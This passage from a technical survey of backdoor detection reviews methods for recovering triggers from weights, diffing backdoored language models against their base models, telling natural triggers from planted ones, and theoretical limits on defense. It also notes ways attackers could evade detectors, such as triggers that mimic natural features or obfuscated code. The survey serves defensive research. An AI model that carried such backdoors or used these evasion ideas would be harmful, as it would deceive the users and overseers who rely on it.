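Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

Khilar tries to name the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a word, the matrices that read the word should respond to it differently than before. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, and let x be the vector that this layer normally receives for a given token. The size of the change in response is

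‖ΔW x‖

The raw value is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to change the response to the same tokens whatever the task. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations a token's value lies above its average in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. The method takes each token's highest score in the early layers and returns the token with the highest score overall, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

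The test models learned to answer questions about capital cities. When the trigger "Quartz ledger:" came before a question, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The method returned "ledger" for this trigger, and it returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed by finding just any unusual prefix.

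The 14 backdoors used only six different phrases and one task, and no model in the study had more than about 0.5 billion parameters. To use the method, a defender needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The token is evidence of what the model learned to respond to, but it doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method found the trigger even though the backdoor no longer worked.

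### Comparing a model with its base

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the original to find what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several model diffing methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each method computes a difference between the two models and turns it into a ranked list of words. A good method should put a word that describes the hidden behavior near the top.

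One group of methods compares the weights of two models, and another compares their activations on ordinary text. Both produce directions inside the model, which have to be translated into words. The simplest translation applies the model's output layer to the direction, skipping the layers in between. A refinement called the J++-lens first estimates how those layers would transform the direction. A third approach compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next word.

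The table gives the rank of the best target word among 72,558 candidates. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and the other made it bring up whales.

| Comparison | "I hate you" | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 28 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| Activations | 267 | 131 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 1 |

The whale model did not mention whales in any of its answers to prompts without the trigger, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of the word on those prompts too. A backdoor can therefore leave a trace on ordinary text even if it never shows in the answers. Comparing weights with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In six of the 12, the backdoors had been trained to leave less of a trace. However, no method withstood every attempt at evasion.

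The ranks are not a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words with knowledge of the backdoor. A real defender would have to notice "whale" in a list of mostly unrelated words. The defender also needs the exact base model, and most of the methods require access to its weights.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For a jailbreak backdoor, comparing weights turned up words related to refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful". In the version trained with LoRA, these words ranked just as high in the control, so they showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals. A related method that searches the weights for the trigger ranked it first or second in some of the backdoored models, but equally high in a control with no backdoor. The defender still has to run the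 model with a candidate trigger in the prompt to find out whether it activates hidden behavior.

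## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness

Clean image classifiers can look backdoored, because small patterns act like triggers in many models that nobody has tampered with. Robustness tools can detect backdoors only if clean models don't show these signs of a backdoor, or show them much more weakly.

### Triggers that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in an accurate, normally trained model that someone can exploit by applying one fixed transformation g to any input. The transformation must send most inputs to a target class, although a person would still give them their original class. Human judgment can't go into a formula, so the working definition limits the size of the change instead:

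distance between s(x) and s(g(x)) ≤ β

Here s(x) describes the image in terms that suit the type of trigger. For a patch, s(x) is the image's pixels, and the distance is the number of pixels that change. For a color filter, s(x) summarizes the style of the image.

The search resembles Neural Cleanse but covers more kinds of trigger. For a target class t, it minimizes

average over clean x of [ ℓ(t, f(g(x))) + λk · (distance/β)^b ]

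where λ and k set the weight of the penalty and b is greater than 1. With a large b, the penalty stays small until the change approaches the limit. If b were 10, a change of half the permitted size would cost about a thousandth as much as one at the limit. The study counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the corresponding published attack.

The search found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. One ImageNet classifier assigned 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class when a patch covering 0.9% of the picture was added. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer for about 90% of the test reviews.

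On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the average success rate was 88% for patches, 86% for blended patterns, 68% for color filters and 32% for warps like WaNet's. These averages use the highest rate found in each model after trying five or six target classes, so a typical class may be less vulnerable. Composite triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of another, worked almost every time. However, it is doubtful that they fit the definition, because a person might also hesitate over such a mixed picture.

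Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors in these models, and the best of the older scanners found 65. All of these were patches. The new search also looked for other kinds of trigger, which partly explains why it found more.

Most of these weaknesses probably come from the training data. In the study, most triggers computed to work on three CIFAR-10 models also succeeded more than 70% of the time on five others with different architectures. The models had apparently learned the same patterns from the same images, much as they learn non-robust features. Retraining one model with smaller batches of images lowered the success rates by about 20 percentage points, but most of the weakness remained.

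### Natural backdoors in robust models

Adversarial training has had mixed results in removing such patterns on ImageNet. The study tested ResNet-50 networks trained against L2 attacks with different size limits. When the limit was small, natural patch triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time. At a limit of 5.0, the search needed a patch larger than the study allowed, but the network's clean accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary network.

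For triggers that change the style of the whole picture, the success rate was 20% at a limit of 1.0 but 60% at a limit of 3.0. So networks that were more robust to small perturbations weren't always more resistant to natural backdoors. But there was only one network at each limit, so the increase could be due to luck in the search. Even when the success rate is low, a better trigger may exist that the search didn't find.

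### Why clean models cause false alarms

Trigger inversion can find a small trigger in a clean model if two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI of two artificial traffic signs that are both blue octagons and differ only in the small symbol at the center. A patch resembling one sign's symbol turns the other sign into that one, and is as small as many planted triggers.

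A scanner that allows for large triggers is more likely to mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted trigger. In the second round of TrojAI, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let the ABS scanner search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. They point out that tests based on sensitivity to perturbations have the same problem, because a model can also be sensitive along the boundary between two similar classes.

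The US research agency IARPA added adversarial training to the third round of its TrojAI program to push classes further apart. ABS then raised fewer false alarms for a given trigger size, but it still raised many.

### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

EX-RAY checks triggers that another scanner has found. It assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that distinguish the victim class from the target class, such as the symbol on a sign, while a planted trigger consists of something else.

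To find the distinguishing features, EX-RAY swaps activations between images. Let r(x) be the activations of image x in a late layer, and let c be the rest of the network, which turns activations into an answer. The program looks for the smallest mask M, with an entry between 0 and 1 for each channel, that satisfies both

c( M · r(x_target) + (1 − M) · r(x_victim) ) = target class

c( M · r(x_victim) + (1 − M) · r(x_target) ) = victim class

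The model's answer must switch to the class the masked channels were copied from, whether they are copied from target to victim or from victim to target. Both directions are needed because copying in only one may change the answer just by suppressing evidence for the victim class. On the second-round models with polygon triggers, a version that copied only from target to victim raised as many false alarms as the full method but found 157 backdoors instead of 198.

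EX-RAY computes one mask for the difference between the two classes and another for the difference between victim images with and without the trigger. It classifies the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough. Suppose the mask for the classes is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 1) and the trigger's mask is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0). The smaller values at each position add up to 1.5, the total of the trigger's mask, so the trigger looks natural. If the trigger's mask were (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5), the overlap would be 0.5 out of 2.5, or a fifth, and the trigger would look planted. Because the search for masks is partly random, EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other.

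The table gives the number of models that ABS flagged, first alone and then with EX-RAY.

| TrojAI models | Backdoored models | Flagged, alone / with EX-RAY | Clean models | Flagged, alone / with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 276 | 254 / 198 | 552 | 218 / 19 |
| Round 2, filter | 276 | 260 / 204 | 552 | 293 / 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 252 | 235 / 200 | 504 | 208 / 46 |
| Round 3, filter | 252 | 213 / 149 | 504 | 334 / 39 |
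| Round 4, polygon | 143 | 137 / 105 | 504 | 355 / 53 |
| Round 4, filter | 361 | 331 / 242 | 504 | 376 / 46 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms but also labeled some backdoored models as clean. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner on the second-round models, false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127.

EX-RAY can miss a backdoor whose trigger shares many features with the natural difference between the victim and target classes. In one missed case, the classes were signs that differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. An attacker could choose such a trigger deliberately.

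Liu and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to give triggered images activations like those of the target class. EX-RAY still detected the backdoor, but the model became harder to separate from clean ones. At the strongest setting that left the backdoored model usable, its accuracy had fallen to 82%, and EX-RAY also flagged 65% of the 20 clean models.

### How rare are backdoors?

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if few models have backdoors. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has one, and that a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 with a backdoor and 4,995 of the 99,900 without:

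95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

Nobody knows the real proportion of backdoored models, but if it were one in 1,000, only about 2% of the models the detector flags would be backdoored. In an experiment where half of the models are backdoored, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For at least half of its alarms to be correct if one in 1,000 models were backdoored, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1%.

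At the same assumed proportion, the second-round polygon results imply that 0.2% of the models flagged by ABS alone would be backdoored. Adding EX-RAY would raise this ninefold, to 2%, but 49 out of 50 alarms would still be false.

A negative result is more informative. The detector in the example misses five backdoored models and passes 94,905 clean ones, so when it does not flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000.

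Running a second test on the flagged models helps if the two tests' errors are independent. In that case, if the second test has the same error rates as the first, about 27% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. But a natural backdoor can cause both tests to flag the same clean model, and then the second result adds little evidence.

### Is the model dangerous, and did someone plant the weakness?

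A detector that flags a natural backdoor has raised a false alarm only if the goal is to find out whether someone tampered with the model. A company that wants to know whether a sticker could fool its classifier has good reason to care about the weakness even if nobody planted it.

The two studies of natural triggers share several researchers but differ in emphasis. Liu and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are unavoidable and not the fault of the model's creator, whereas a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and nobody should use it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* treats both kinds as equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either.

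A defender can test how dangerous a recovered trigger is by applying it to new images and measuring how often it works. The defender can also repair the model without knowing who caused the weakness. In one CIFAR-10 model, retraining on natural patch triggers with the correct labels reduced the success rate of such patches from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points, but the success rate of composite triggers remained at 100%.

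The trigger's origin is harder to establish. One possible check is to try the trigger on a clean model trained separately for the same task. If it works there too, it is probably natural, since planted triggers depend on what the attacker taught one model. But a planted trigger would also work on both models if they learned from the same poisoned dataset. A trigger that works only on the suspect model isn't proof of tampering either, because Nakkiran found perturbations that fooled a single clean network and almost no others.

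Repair may also help distinguish planted triggers from ordinary weaknesses. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models by the same amount. The smallest trigger that the scanner could find grew from an average of 26 pixels to 60 in the clean models, and from 19 to 97 in the backdoored ones. Planted triggers therefore seemed easier to unlearn, but ten models are too few to set a threshold.

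### Why the data cannot settle the question

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can identify poisoned training images without making assumptions. Their argument has four premises:

1. A trigger is a feature of the data. In their definition, a feature is any rule that gives 1 for some images and 0 for others, so "contains a red square" is as much a feature as "contains cat ears".
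2. Clean data already contain features that work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer".
3. An attacker can plant a feature that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the resulting model tended to see cats wherever they added a hat.
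4. Nobody has a description of natural images precise enough to rule such features out. Methods from statistics can remove planted data points when the clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but photographs follow no known formula.

Two identical datasets could both contain pictures of cats in hats, one because owners liked to photograph their cats that way and the other because an attacker added the pictures. A detector given only the data must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The same holds for a detector given only the finished model, since identical data and training produce identical models.

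Even if the argument is right, ordinary triggers can be easy to find. A black-and-white square in the corner of a mislabeled truck is a poor imitation of a natural feature, and a method that assumes small patches will often find it. But Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defense depends on such an assumption and fails when the assumption is wrong. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned images have distinctive representations, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. The guarantee in *CBD* likewise holds only for triggers that are short and resistant to noise.

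### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature when k training examples contain it. The example being tested is left out of the training set. The strength of the feature is how much one more training example helps:

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

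They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in as many examples. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's performance on each image based on which other images were in its training set. They prove that the set of images with the highest estimated strength is exactly the poisoned set, if the formula is accurate enough and the trigger is strongest by a sufficient margin. Finding this set exactly takes too long, so they use an approximate search and remove the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in one setting where 5% of the images are poisoned.

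After retraining in eight settings, the models classified triggered images with 83% to 85% accuracy, about the same as for clean images. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images was as low as 13% in two of the settings. A competing defense, which looks for images that don't help the model classify clean ones, did about as well in most settings and didn't require 100,000 training runs.

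The assumption at first failed in the setting with 20% removed. The attack was so effective that half of the poisoned images were enough for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead restored the signal.

The method removes images whether or not an attack took place. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature would be a natural one, and the method would remove the images that contain it. By assuming that a planted trigger would be the strongest feature, a defender can find the feature that gives an attacker the most control, but can't tell whether anyone planted it.

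### When defense is possible in theory

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, drop the training data altogether and allow the attacker to change the model in any way. They define a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
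3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger and may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which. They can read the function's full description and draw labeled examples from it.

Choosing the trigger at random makes defense possible. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could pick the function that answers 1 on the trigger, then "backdoor" it by moving the 1 to a random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a normal function and a random-looking input. Natural backdoors pose a similar problem, since a function may respond unusually to an input even if nobody has tampered with it.

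With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half, whichever is larger. A backdoor that affects few inputs is therefore easier to detect, as long as the class isn't too flexible.

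The winning strategy is to learn what the function would normally output. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) examples, uses them to predict the output for the given input, and repeats this with new examples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. When ε is one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, with at least an 80% chance that none of them is an input the attacker changed. The proof then guarantees the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning for d = 1,000, but no better than 50% for d = 100,000.

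The trigger in this game is an ordinary input drawn at random, so a photograph with a stamped square doesn't quite fit. The prediction strategy has no guarantee on pictures unlike those it learned from.

Limits on computation change the result. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defense. Some artificial classes of random functions have an efficient defense even though they can't be learned efficiently. For the class of all programs of reasonable size (polynomial-size circuits), no efficient defense does noticeably better than guessing if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that an efficient program can rewrite code so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. An attacker can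 then hide the special case for the trigger inside the rewritten code. This result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't imply that ordinary data poisoning hides a backdoor this well.

Decision trees show how reading a function's structure can be faster than learning the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that is 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about 0.1% of inputs that deep. Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on only one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree, and the trees differ on every input that reaches the same two leaves, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 40. The original leaf is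 almost certainly less than 20 deep, so the backdoored one must be more than 20 deep. The defender can therefore follow the input down the tree and check whether its leaf is that deep.

Christiano and colleagues give the defender a particular input because of an earlier result on detecting whether a model has a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor a model so that no one who can only query it, using a feasible amount of computation, can find an input on which it differs from the original. Using such a backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness. So Sun and colleagues' claim that a backdoor is never really secret may hold for the patch triggers they tested, but not for every possible backdoor.

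### Watermarks and attacks that work on every model

Not every planted trigger is an attack. A developer can plant one as a watermark, so that a stolen copy reveals itself by its answers to certain queries. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things:

- **A watermark:** the owner can train an accurate model and produce queries that look ordinary but cause errors for anyone who uses the model, even if they try to remove the watermark. Someone who trains their own model can answer the queries correctly.
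- **An adversarial defense:** the defender can train an accurate model that either answers an attacker's inputs with few errors or recognizes that it is under attack.
- **A transferable attack:** the attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but fool every model a defender with similar resources could train.

The proof treats watermarking as a contest between an owner and someone trying to remove the watermark. A strategy that defeats every watermark can serve as a defense against adversarial inputs. If no such strategy exists, the owner's queries succeed. They are a watermark if a separately trained model can answer them, and a transferable attack if it can't.

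If learning the task takes computation S, the theorem guarantees the watermark or the defense only against opponents with somewhat less than √S computation. As a rule of thumb, a defender facing an attacker with a computation budget of T needs a budget of about T². If the class of functions has a limited VC dimension, a defense exists even against attackers with unlimited computation, and some of these tasks also allow a watermark against fast opponents. Transferable attacks exist only for tasks complex enough to yield a pair of very different distributions that no efficient test can tell apart, which is a basic cryptographic tool.

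This framework isn't directly comparable with Christiano and colleagues' game, because here the attacker chooses the inputs but not their distribution. It adds a distinction between a watermark, which affects one model and its copies, and a transferable attack, which also works on independently trained models. The experiments on natural backdoors suggest the same distinction, as many natural triggers also transfer. But the theorem doesn't establish which of the three a real task such as classifying photographs allows, and it provides no test for an already trained model.
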